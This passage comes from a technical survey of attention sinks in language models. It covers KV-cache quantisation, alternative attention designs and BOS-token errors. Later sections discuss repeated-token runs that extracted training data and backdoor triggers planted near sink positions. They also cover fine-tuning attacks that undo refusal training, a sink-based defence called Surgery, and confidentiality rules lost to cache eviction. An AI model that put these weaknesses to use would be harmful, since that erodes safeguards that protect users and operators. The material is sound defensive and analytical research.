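| 4 bits, one scale per tensor | 0.297 | 10.1 | 3.00 |
| One scale per 16 numbers | 0.0269 | 5.90 | 0.0291 |
| + rotation of keys | 0.0187 | 6.95 | 0.281 |
| + first four tokens in 16 bits | 0.0168 | 7.05 | 0.249 |
| + average key removed | 0.0111 | 0.0167 | 0.0125 |
| + layer 0 in 16 bits | 0.0103 | 0.0147 | 0.0097 |
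| 8 bits, one scale per tensor | 0.0037 | 3.86 | 0.0040 |

Protecting the first four tokens does little by itself, in line with the 4-bit results of Lee and colleagues. It is mainly useful because it makes the next step, subtracting the average key, work. Without protected sinks, subtracting the average key raised the divergence for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.0187 to 0.0233, probably because a sink's key is short and does not resemble the average. In the earlier example, subtracting an average of 4 moves the ordinary keys to between −1 and 1 but the sink's key to −3.9, so the smallest key in magnitude becomes the largest.

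Most of the benefit comes from protecting the first token. With the average key removed, protecting one token gave 98% of the gain of protecting four in Llama-3.1-8B and 80% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Protecting 8 or 16 tokens added no measurable benefit.

The finished recipe holds 1.63 times as many tokens as an 8-bit cache. On mathematics problems, repeated runs with five models found no significant difference from a 16-bit cache, though a loss of less than about 3.5 points could have gone undetected. The recipe may lose more accuracy on very long texts. In a simulated retrieval test with texts of 120,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost about 10 points, while another model running in vLLM stayed within 1.5 points of its 16-bit score. Zhang did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests.

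Sinks also caused a numerical problem in the attention software. When a strong sink took most of the attention, thousands of other weights became too small for the 16-bit format to represent accurately. Multiplying the weights by 1,024 before converting them to that format solved this with no drawback. Tests on random data had not revealed the problem, so developers should test such software on the caches of real models.

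### A collapse that sink protection does not repair

Protecting the sinks was not enough for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With a 4-bit cache, its divergence was 7.05 even when the first four tokens were kept in 16 bits. An 8-bit cache, which operators often regard as safe, also ruined the model's output.

The cause is a constant in the model's weights. Models of the Qwen2 family compute a key as

k = W h + b

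where h is the normalised hidden state, W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a learned vector, the key bias. The bias is the same for every token, and in the first layer, layer 0, it is very large. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to reason, the average key accounts for 98% of the length of layer 0's keys. Rotary position encoding changes the bias from one position to the next, but the channels that rotate slowly keep much of it.

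Adding a constant to every key does not change the attention weights in exact arithmetic, but in a low-bit cache it uses up precision needed to represent the differences between tokens. E4M3, the 8-bit floating-point format in these tests, can only represent values 8 apart between 64 and 128. If the bias puts a channel near 96 and the tokens vary by 2 on either side, entries of 94, 96 and 98 all become 96. This removes the differences between these tokens in that channel, and the error in layer 0 probably spreads through all later layers.

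Every token's key has this problem, so protecting a few tokens cannot solve it. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an 8-bit cache, the divergence was 3.86 without protection and 3.79 with the first four tokens kept in 16 bits. Keeping layer 0 in 16 bits as well reduced the divergence to 0.033.

Zhang compared several repairs in vLLM on the first 200 problems of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

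| Cache | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 72.5 | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| 8 bits | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 8 bits, layer 0 in 16 bits | 72.0 | 71.5 | 61.0 |
| 8 bits, key bias subtracted | 73.0 | 69.0 | 48.0 |
| 8 bits, position-averaged bias subtracted | 71.5 | 57.0 | 50.0 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little. For example, a repeat of the layer 0 repair on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 68.5%. But the collapse and the recovery are far too large to be due to chance. In a model with 28 layers, keeping layer 0 in 16 bits makes an 8-bit cache only 1/28 larger.

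The last two repairs subtract one fixed vector per layer from all keys after the position encoding. They fully restore Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only partly restore the two reasoning models. Choosing between these two repairs by perplexity would have been misleading, because on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the position-averaged vector gave better perplexity (21.5 against 32.1) but lower accuracy. The layer 0 repair is also imperfect, since it raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 6.27 to 7.33.

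At 4 bits, keeping layer 0 in 16 bits is not enough to match the accuracy of a 16-bit cache. With vLLM's own 4-bit format, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved none of the 500 problems in MATH-500. With layer 0 in 16 bits it solved 65.9%, clearly fewer than the 71.2% it solved with a 16-bit cache. The full recipe, which also removes the average key, reached 72.0%. Subtracting the bias exactly, before the position encoding, and adding it back when computing the scores gave even lower divergences in simulations with five Qwen2-family models. Zhang did not test this method in vLLM.

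Other researchers had already reported the collapse and traced the large keys to the bias. Zhang adds a control, a Llama model that has no key bias and that DeepSeek gave the same reasoning training. It scored 67.0% with an 8-bit cache and 68.4% with a 16-bit one, so the reasoning training is not the cause. However, not every Qwen model collapses. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 73.0% with 8 bits and 70.0% with 16.

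### Tokens and layers in one memory budget

Protecting a layer takes far more memory than protecting a few tokens. In a full-length conversation with Llama-3.1-8B, keeping one layer in 16 bits takes 512 MiB, while keeping four tokens in 16 bits across all layers takes 512 KiB. *MultiAlloc* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the two as competing uses of one memory budget. Before deployment, its software estimates the damage to each layer at different numbers of bits and how many tokens per group need full precision. It then chooses the combination with the lowest estimated damage that fits the budget. At equal memory, this gave the best overall accuracy of four methods on all five models tested.

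The layer estimates are designed to find weak points such as layer 0 in the Qwen models. The token estimates are less suited to sinks. MultiAlloc ranks tokens by the total size of the numbers in their keys and protects the highest, so a sink whose key contains small numbers would rank near the bottom. Operators using such a method should still explicitly exempt the sinks from quantisation.

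## Models with a built-in sink or no sink

During training, most models develop sinks on tokens not designed for that role, so cache software has to find and protect those tokens afterwards. Developers training a new model can instead give it a dedicated sink or remove its need for one.

### Four designs

The simplest design puts the same learned sink token at the start of every training text and leaves the attention formula unchanged. The token has a key and a value in every layer and takes up a place in the KV cache like any other token.

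Softmax-off-by-one, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023, adds 1 to the denominator:

α_j = exp(s_j) / (1 + exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_t))

The weights now sum to less than one, so a head can leave attention unused. With scores of 5, 0, 0 and 0, they sum to 0.993. Subtracting 10 from every score would leave the weights from ordinary softmax unchanged, but here it reduces their sum to 0.007. The extra 1 in the denominator has the same effect as a token whose key and value are all zeros, because such a token always scores 0 and exp(0) = 1.

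OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the 1 with a number that each head learns, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes:

α_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_t))

Here b is the sink's logit, or score before softmax. The sink has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the output. Suppose a head should leave 80% of its attention unused in a text of 1,000 equally relevant tokens. With the extra 1 in the denominator, every token's score has to fall to about −8.3. With a learned logit, the scores can stay at 0 if b is about 8.3. However, as MIT HAN Lab points out, b is the same for every query, whereas a sink token's key can match some queries better than others.

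The fourth design, gated attention, keeps ordinary softmax and scales the head's output afterwards:

g_t = σ(W x_t)

o′_t = g_t ⊙ o_t

In these formulas, x_t is the current token's normalised hidden state, W is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. When a head has no useful output to contribute, its gate can be close to zero.

A sink logit is also a kind of gate. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that it gives the same result as ordinary softmax attention multiplied by

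σ(log(exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_t)) − b)

This gate is a single number per head, and it opens when the scores are high. The gate in gated attention depends on the current token's hidden state instead.

### StreamingLLM's pretraining test

Xiao and colleagues compared the first two designs with ordinary attention by training three models of 160 million parameters from scratch. These are the perplexities on one book with a cache of 1,024 tokens. For the third model, the first token kept is the learned sink:

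| Initial tokens kept | Ordinary softmax | Extra 1 | Learned sink token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.87 | 29,214 | 1,235 |
| 1 | 18.49 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| 2 | 18.05 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| 4 | 18.05 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with a learned sink token needs to keep only that token, while the ordinary model needs to keep two initial tokens. MIT HAN Lab says the ordinary model needed four, but keeping more than two made no difference. The sink token did not otherwise harm the model; for instance, accuracy on the easier ARC questions was 45.6% with it and 45.2% without it.

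The learned sink therefore saves one token, but the first row shows that losing it raises perplexity to 1,235, while the ordinary model reaches only 27.87 without its initial tokens. A dedicated sink can make a model depend more heavily on a single cache entry.

The model with the extra 1 did worst when the initial tokens were not kept, although the extra 1 is always available and should have made a plain window safer. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model still used ordinary initial tokens as sinks. This may be partly because the extra 1 has a fixed score of 0, but the experiment did not test this and covered only one small model per design.

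### What gating does to sinks

Alibaba's Qwen team tested gates at much larger scale. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for any one token, on 400 billion tokens. The activation column averages the largest value in each layer's hidden states:

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
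|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On the output, one number per entry | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the output, one number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

Sinks nearly disappear only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the current token, and it can close almost completely. This fits the no-op account, since a head whose gate can close doesn't need a sink to keep its output near zero. Gating the values cuts the largest activations by 88% but leaves a sizeable sink, which is further evidence that large activations and sinks can occur separately.

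The lower perplexity does not show that sinks had been harming the model, because the gate that never falls below 0.5 achieved nearly half of the improvement while leaving the sink almost intact. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's non-linearity, which lets the attention layer compute functions it otherwise could not.

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, found that gating also affects training, because a nearly closed gate weakens the gradient that reaches the first token's value. In Pythia-410M, gates reduced that gradient from 25.4 to 5.7 times the average for other tokens, and the largest activation from 320 to 67. These results fit the earlier finding that massive activations form in response to concentrated gradients.

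### Longer texts and fewer bits

Gating made little difference to long texts until the researchers extended the models beyond their training length. At 32,000 tokens, the longest texts in training, the ordinary model scored 79.50 on RULER and the gated one 79.77. Qiu, Wang and colleagues then extended both to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that changes the rotation rates of the position encoding:

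| Text length after extension | Ordinary | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 32,000 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | 31.65 | 58.82 |

They hypothesise that a sink fits the original rotation rates and adapts poorly when those change, while a gate does not depend on them. The scores measure how well a model handles a new position encoding, not how well it handles eviction.

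The evidence on quantisation is less direct. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, quantised the weights and activations of 24-billion-parameter models to 4 bits. The average score on 11 benchmarks fell from 52.71 to 50.89 for a model with gated attention, and from 54.79 to 53.43 for one with a second gate after each normalisation step. This comparison had no ungated model, so it does not show how much gated attention itself helped, and it did not test a quantised KV cache separately.

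The second gate targets what Qiu, Huang and colleagues call residual sinks, channels with unusually large values for almost every token. They found residual sinks even in gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next, an Alibaba model with gated attention, so removing attention sinks does not remove every outlier that makes quantisation difficult. MIT HAN Lab speculates that the sink logits help gpt-oss tolerate 4-bit weights, but cites no test of this.

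### How much of the sink remains

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, compared three of the designs directly. They trained models of 340 million parameters for 10,000 steps, long enough for sinks to form but too short for useful benchmark scores. The table counts heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.3:

| Design | Heads with a sink | Range of activations |
|---|---|---|
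| Ordinary softmax | 34.89% | −270.5 to 178.9 |
| Extra 1 | 16.36% | −47.6 to 83.9 |
| Learned sink logit | 8.78% | −36.3 to 106.6 |
| Gated attention | 2.00% | −49.1 to 23.3 |

Reports disagree on whether gpt-oss still has attention sinks on real tokens. Qiu, Huang and colleagues write that its learned sinks effectively remove them, and that massive activations disappear too. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still finds sinks on the BOS token in gpt-oss-20b, particularly in the middle layers. Qiu, Huang and colleagues averaged attention over all layers, which can hide sinks that occur in only some of them. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) supports the second finding with a test for another model, in which the first token remained the main sink in several heads after a sink logit was added to each head.

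"Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs" suggests that sinks persist in gpt-oss because the sink logit has no value vector, so the model cannot use it to add a constant to the output. Evidence against this comes from Gu and colleagues, who removed every first-token sink in their small models by adding a key with a value of zero. That key could score differently for each query, while the sink logit is the same for every query, and this may matter more than the missing value vector.

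### What the cache still has to keep

| Design | What to protect | Plain sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| Learned sink token | The sink token | Unsafe once the token leaves |
| Extra 1 | Initial tokens, in the only eviction test described here | Collapsed in that test |
| Learned sink logit | Possibly the first token, in layers with full attention | Safe in layers trained with a window |
| Gated attention | Probably nothing | Promising, but needs testing |

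The sink logit is part of the model's weights, so cache eviction and quantisation cannot affect it. In gpt-oss, layers with a 128-token window alternate with full-attention layers. The windowed layers lose access to the first token after 128 tokens, both in training and in use, so their caches don't need to keep it beyond that point.

Adding a window to the other layers still means losing the text that leaves the window. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) replaced full attention in gpt-oss-120b with 8,192-token windows, but only in layers that a test on long texts had identified as suitable.

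The deletion formula gives a rough estimate of how removing the first token affects a model with gated attention. In one layer of the ordinary model that Qiu, Wang and colleagues examined, the first token received 83% of the attention, so deleting it would multiply the other weights by 1/0.17, or about 5.9. With gates, it received 4%, and the factor would be 1.04. But these figures are averages, and individual heads may still have a strong sink, so operators should test a plain window before relying on it.

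Software that finds sinks by looking for massive activations can also misidentify them in these models. If it always protects the five tokens with the largest activations, it will protect five tokens even when none of them is a sink.

### When software leaves out the sink logit

A model with sink logits gives wrong results if the attention software ignores them. Take a head with b = 3 and three tokens that score 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.1 for the sink and 7.4, 2.7 and 1 for the tokens:

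| Computation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sink logit | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Without it | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | – |

Leaving out the sink's logit makes every token's weight 2.8 times too large, as evicting a sink with a weight of 0.64 would. Software makes the same error if it computes the sink's weight, discards it and rescales the other weights to sum to one. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that gpt-oss discards the sink's weight without rescaling.

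A subtler error can come from confusing a stored value of b with exp(b). *Implementing Flash-Attention with Softmax Offset (Sinks)* writes the term as a positive number added directly to the denominator, which corresponds to exp(b) in the formula above. A program that added b instead would use 3 rather than 20.1 in this example, and the weights would again be too large.

Subtracting the average key, as the 4-bit recipe does, is harmless with ordinary softmax, but with a sink logit it moves attention from the tokens to the sink unless the software lowers b by as much as the scores fall. If the three scores above all fall by 2 and b stays at 3, the tokens' combined weight drops from 36% to 7%. The software has to compute the correction for each query, because the amount subtracted from the scores depends on the query.

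Several libraries lacked support for the sink term. Hugging Face's gpt-oss documentation says that SDPA, PyTorch's standard attention function, does not work with these models, and recommends two alternatives. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, warns against training gpt-oss with FlashAttention 3 because it cannot compute the gradients for attention sinks. Unsloth's *gpt-oss Reinforcement Learning* describes a workaround that applies the sink after FlashAttention has finished, using the output and the logarithm of the summed exponentials. The gate formula above makes this possible in principle, but Unsloth's developers soon ran into problems. These are documented gaps in support, mostly for training, and not reports of a library that silently returned wrong answers. Operators can check for such errors by comparing a new attention program's output with that of a simple reference implementation.

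### What it costs to remove sinks

Whether removing sinks makes a model worse depends on the method. Zuhri and colleagues' Softpick changes softmax so that attention weights can be exactly zero and need not sum to one. It eliminated sinks at both model sizes they tested. With 340 million parameters, it performed about as well as softmax, but with 1.8 billion, its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was 43.5%, compared with 49.4% for softmax. One reason may be that over a fifth of the larger model's attention heads produced almost no output.

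Suppressing large activations directly is riskier still. When Qiu, Huang and colleagues capped them at 100 while training a two-billion-parameter model, training failed. With gated attention, the model trained even with a cap of 10, and its final loss of 1.960 was slightly below the 1.964 of the ordinary model without a cap. The model evidently needs a way to scale down a head's output, and a gate can do this instead of a sink.

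The most effective version of the gate added 201 million parameters to the 15-billion-parameter model and less than 2% to its running time, while a version with one gate value per head added only 1.6 million parameters. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that gates also increase memory use during training, and reports comparable loss with its own methods, one of which strengthens the first-token sink. Sinks therefore seem to be a problem mainly for compression, and less for the quality of the uncompressed model. The MiniMax developers left the sink logit out of their final design because it added parameters and complexity without fully removing the original sink.

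The sink logit in gpt-oss also does more than prevent sinks. These models compute each value as v_j = W h_j + c, where the constant c is the same for every token. If the sink takes a share p of the attention, the head's output is

o = α_1 W h_1 + … + α_t W h_t + (1 − p) c

With ordinary softmax the weights sum to one, so the head always adds c at full strength. With the sink logit, the strength of c varies with the scores, and in the example above it is 36%. The sink can therefore affect a constant in the output even without a value vector, which further weakens the explanation that "Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs" gives for the remaining sinks. Software that omits the logit gets both the attention weights and this constant wrong.

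## Missing, repeated and altered sink tokens

A complete, full-precision cache can still contain the wrong sinks. This happens when the prompt starts with the wrong token, or when later text triggers the mechanism that normally marks the first token. Sink protection helps in neither case, because it only preserves what the model computed during prefill.

### A missing or doubled BOS token

Either the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, or the chat template, which adds the markers around each message, can add the BOS token. If neither does, the prompt has no BOS token, and if both do, it has two.

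The effect of a missing BOS token depends on how the model was trained. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens and tested them on 100 texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. Each training sequence packed several documents together. In some models, tokens could attend to earlier documents in the sequence, while in others they could attend only to their own document.

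| BOS token in training | Attention across documents | BOS token in the test | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Fixed at the start of every sequence | Yes | Yes | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Fixed at the start of every sequence | Yes | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| None | No | No | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Before each document | No | Yes | 83.33% | 2.67 |
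| Before each document | No | No | 50.24% | 2.68 |
| Fixed at the start of every sequence | No | Yes | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Fixed at the start of every sequence | No | No | 0.00% | 7.78 |

A loss of 2.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 15, and 7.56 to about 1,900. Only the models with a fixed BOS token collapsed without it. Their training sequences never began with an ordinary token, so they did not need to learn to turn one into a sink. The other models' sequences probably did, because packed text is often cut in the middle of a document. Because the test changes the input directly, it shows that removing the token causes the effect, but it does not separate the effect of losing the sink from that of losing any other function the token has.

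Released models vary too. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* removed or repeated the BOS token at the start of 1,024 web texts of up to 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss, one BOS | Loss, none | Loss, eight | Sink heads, one BOS | Sink heads, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.66 | 2.79 | 2.93 | 93.69% | 89.40% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.22 | 3.32 | 3.92 | 90.32% | 79.49% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.44 | 2.39 | 2.91 | 87.45% | 1.87% |

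The Llama models build a sink on whatever token comes first. From the third layer on, Llama-3.1-8B has as many sink heads without the BOS token as with it, but removing the token still raises perplexity by about 14%. Adding a second BOS token raises the loss only from 2.66 to 2.68, which increases perplexity by about 2%.

Removing the BOS token eliminates nearly all of Mistral's attention sinks but slightly lowers its loss, so removing the sink does not badly damage every model. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* attributes this to sliding-window attention, which would have left the first token outside the attention window during training and led the model to learn other solutions. The test texts were 64 tokens long, which is too short to show whether Mistral would also perform well without the BOS token in a long conversation.

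Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, separated the effect of the token from that of its position by swapping the BOS token with the 16th token. After the swap, 92% of heads in Llama-2-7B had a sink at the first position and 76% had one at the 16th. In Mistral-7B-v0.3 the figures were 17% and 64%, so most of its sinks moved with the BOS token.

Missing BOS tokens have distorted published test results. In *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, saishf asked why Google's Gemma-2-9B did so badly on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, and a commenter pointed to a score of 0 in mathematics. The maintainers replied that the most likely cause was their test software, which had not added the BOS token. In *Bad test results using lm-evaluation-harness*, smart-liu reported the same problem with the older Gemma-7B, whose scores matched those in Google's paper after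 an update added the token.

The error recurs with new models. The developers of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, made the BOS token compulsory in May 2023 and then revised their published perplexities (ggerganov, 2023, *llama : require first token to be BOS*). In April 2026 they had to switch the token on explicitly for Gemma 4 (ggerganov, 2026, *convert : set "add bos" == True for Gemma 4*).

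Doubled BOS tokens are also a known problem. llama.cpp's *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos* corrects a mismatch between settings that could leave two BOS tokens in a prompt. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker from Unsloth warns that training with two BOS tokens and then running the model with one ruins a fine-tune. The 2% rise in perplexity for Llama-3.1-8B is much milder, but that model had not been trained on the doubled token.

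Some of the damage from a missing marker may be unrelated to sinks. *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (2024) describes translation models whose training examples were separated by an end-of-sequence token. Without that token before the source sentence, a model with 410 million parameters translated no better than one with 160 million. The paper attributes this to the models having learned to treat the token as the signal to start a translation.

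### Long runs of one token

Some models, when asked to repeat a word many times, eventually switch to unrelated text. Researchers reported in 2023 that ChatGPT could reproduce parts of its training data this way. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the switch to the mechanism that creates the first-token sink.

That mechanism relies on the first token's attention output being its own value vector, unmixed with any other. A long run of identical tokens produces nearly the same output. In the first layer every copy has the same value v, since rotary position encoding changes only queries and keys. Suppose the last copy gives a combined weight w to the tokens before the run, and let r be the length of the longest value vector. Its attention output o then satisfies

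‖o − v‖ ≤ 2wr

If 495 copies follow five other tokens and attention is spread evenly, w is 0.01, and the output differs from that of a true first token by at most 2% of r. Yona and colleagues prove that the difference shrinks towards zero as the run grows, and that the same holds after any number of layers. A few neurons in an early feed-forward block then write massive activations for the copies, as they do for a first token.

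Two findings support this account. In attention maps of Llama-2-7B, repeated copies of "the" receive about as much attention as a normal first token, but this alone shows only a resemblance. Setting one or two of those neurons to zero in LLaMA-1, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models sharply reduced the large hidden states of both the first token and the repeats, which is stronger evidence that the two share a cause.

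The softmax formula suggests how false sinks could derail a model. Suppose the true sink has a weight of 0.8 and all other text shares 0.2. If 99 copies now score as high as the sink, the rest of the text, including the user's instruction, is left with

0.2 / (0.2 + 100 × 0.8) ≈ 0.0025

or a quarter of one per cent. Evicting a sink has the opposite effect.

The number of repeats needed to create a sink ranged from 450 in LLaMA-1-7B to 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and some words never created one in Llama-2. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how false sinks would lead to the release of training data.

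Their repair leaves the first token alone. At every later position, it gives the responsible neuron the value it has for an ordinary token, both in prefill and in decode. They show that this reduces the divergence in two examples with LLaMA-1, but they don't measure how often it works. They did measure the cost on five standard benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | LLaMA-1-7B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 |
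|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which is fair for Llama-2, but Mistral got worse on all five tests, by 0.7 points on average. The repair may also suppress the useful sinks that Llama-2-7B forms on full stops and line breaks, although there is no sign of harm in that model's scores.

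Kiya and colleagues tested the idea of unmixed values more directly, using sequences of 64 identical tokens with no BOS token. With nothing before the run, w is zero and every copy's output is exactly v. Llama-3.2-3B developed massive activations at every position, even though attention was spread over the whole sequence. When the researchers put a different token near the start, the large activations appeared before it and subsided after it. The pattern was consistent in three of the five models, but in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Pythia-1B it was weaker and depended on the chosen tokens.

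In a second experiment they forced the 16th token of ordinary text to attend only to itself, much as Li, Jiang and colleagues had done in Llama-2-7B. The share of heads with a sink at that token rose from 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral. Unmixed values are therefore a cause of sinks in all five models, but their effect is stronger in some models than in others.

This may also explain why repeated BOS tokens cause harm. A second BOS token can attend only to itself and an identical copy, so its first-layer output is unmixed and it can become a second sink.

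Some failures on repeated words have causes other than false sinks. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small Llama and Qwen models to count ten copies of "apple", and three gave a wrong number. Attention was spread over the list much as it was when one word differed, and the BOS token still received the most attention. A simple linear model could recover the correct count from the hidden states, but a feed-forward block late in the network replaced it with a wrong one. Disabling that block changed the answer, so that block caused the error.

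Long runs of a repeated token could also defeat sink protection that relies on massive activations, as KVSink does. If hundreds of repeats have activations as large as the first token's, they could fill the few protected places, leaving the real sink unprotected from rounding. Su and Yuan's tests on ordinary text would not reveal this.

### Fine-tuning that changes sinks

Companies that offer fine-tuning train a model on data the customer uploads, and even a small share of harmful examples can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Sinks play a part in such attacks, since research cited in *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) indicates that triggers planted in a model during training work better near sink positions. *Surgery* itself uses sinks for defence.

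Their method compares how strongly each head attends to the sink in two sets of texts. Both contain harmful requests, but one set pairs them with harmful answers and the other with refusals. The sink value of a head is the average weight that other tokens give to the sink token, and the sink divergence of head h is

d_h = (sink value on harmful answers) − (sink value on refusals)

A head with sink values of 0.62 and 0.58 has a divergence of 0.04. During fine-tuning, Surgery adds a penalty to the usual loss:

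total loss = loss on the customer's data + λ × average of max(0, d_h) over all heads

The penalty applies only to heads with a positive divergence and pushes them towards zero or below. The strength λ is normally 300.

In the main test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest came from GSM8K. The harmful score is the percentage of unsafe replies to new malicious requests, as judged by a classifier. The best competing method is the one with the lowest harmful score among six other defences:

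| Model | Harmful score: no defence | Best competing method | Surgery | GSM8K accuracy: no defence | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.6 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.3 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 90.7 | 89.7 |

These scores use requests from BeaverTails, which also supplied the harmful training examples. On requests from two other datasets, Surgery reduced Llama-3-8B's harmful score from 28.75 to 9.50 on HarmBench and from 30.91 to 12.95 on SorryBench. It added about three minutes to an 11-minute training run and increased memory use by 5%.

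The results depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At ten times the normal rate, Surgery had a harmful score of 23.3 and a GSM8K accuracy of only 6.2%. Most of the other defences lost their accuracy too, but AsFT kept an accuracy of 71.7%, with a harmful score of 19.3.

Liu and colleagues argue that heads with positive divergence play a causal role in learning harmful behaviour, but part of their evidence is a correlation. With one of the competing defences, raising the harmful share of the data from 0 to 50% increased the number of such heads only from 553 to 580, out of 1,024. Harmful answers and refusals may also differ in length, and length affects the average attention on a sink whatever the content.

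*Surgery* also describes disabling heads of each kind, which could have settled the question, but it reports the result inconsistently. According to one passage, disabling heads with positive divergence made the model more harmful, but according to the figure caption and the later argument, it made the model less harmful.

The fine-tuning results come from an intervention, and they show that the penalty limits harmful learning. They do not show that it works through sinks, because changing a head's weights to alter its sink value also changes what else the head does. In an appendix experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the sink value in the penalty with the size of each head's output, which sorted about half the heads differently. At its best setting, this version had a harmful score of 9.4 on Llama-3-8B, against 8.9 for Surgery, and 11.6 on Gemma-2-9B, against 8.2. A penalty that did not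 use sinks therefore achieved 97% of Surgery's reduction in harmful score on Llama and 82% on Gemma, with higher GSM8K accuracy on both.

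## Instructions and confidential prompts lost through eviction

A system prompt usually contains several instructions, such as how to answer and what to keep secret. Sink protection preserves none of them, so a model can keep writing fluently after the eviction policy has deleted a rule it was supposed to follow.

Suppose a system prompt opens with a 40-token confidentiality rule, followed by a 160-token task instruction, and the cache has room for 100 tokens. StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the latest 96. The rule is left with 4 of its 40 tokens, or 10%, and the task instruction with 96 of 160, or 60%. In Meta's Llama format, the first four tokens would be opening markers, so nothing of the rule would remain. The same arithmetic for other cache sizes gives:

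| Cache size in tokens | Overall retention | Share of the rule kept | Share of the task kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| 164 | 82% | 10% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| 50 | 25% | 10% | 29% |

At 82% retention, the cache already holds only the first four tokens of the rule but still holds the complete task instruction. In a 100-token cache, Garcia's 10% guard would protect only the first 10 tokens of the rule, so it covers a whole system instruction only if that instruction is short.

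### Uneven loss across instructions

Chen and colleagues measured this kind of loss with five policies: StreamingLLM, H2O, SnapKV, TOVA and K-Norm. They used Qwen2.5 14B and Llama3 8B (Llama 3.1, according to the published version's abstract). They tested the models on a modified version of IFEval with 541 prompts, whose instructions a program can check, such as a required language for the reply. They compressed only the part of the cache that held the instructions.

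With StreamingLLM, accuracy fell at a different rate for each type of instruction. In prompts with several instructions, Llama3 almost always replied in the required language at high cache retention, but its accuracy on this instruction dropped quickly as retention fell. It continued to follow other types of instruction at much lower retention.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons why eviction harms some instructions more than others. Some instructions depend on a few tokens that carry most of their meaning, so losing those tokens does unusual damage even when the prompt contains nothing else. Eviction can also be biased, removing a larger share of one instruction than of another. To separate the two effects, they ranked the instruction types by accuracy with a full cache and with a compressed one, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. As compression increased, agreement broke down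 sooner for prompts with several instructions than for prompts with one. Differences in sensitivity to lost tokens would not alone predict this result, but the comparison does not measure how much of the loss comes from bias.

### How leakage rises and then falls

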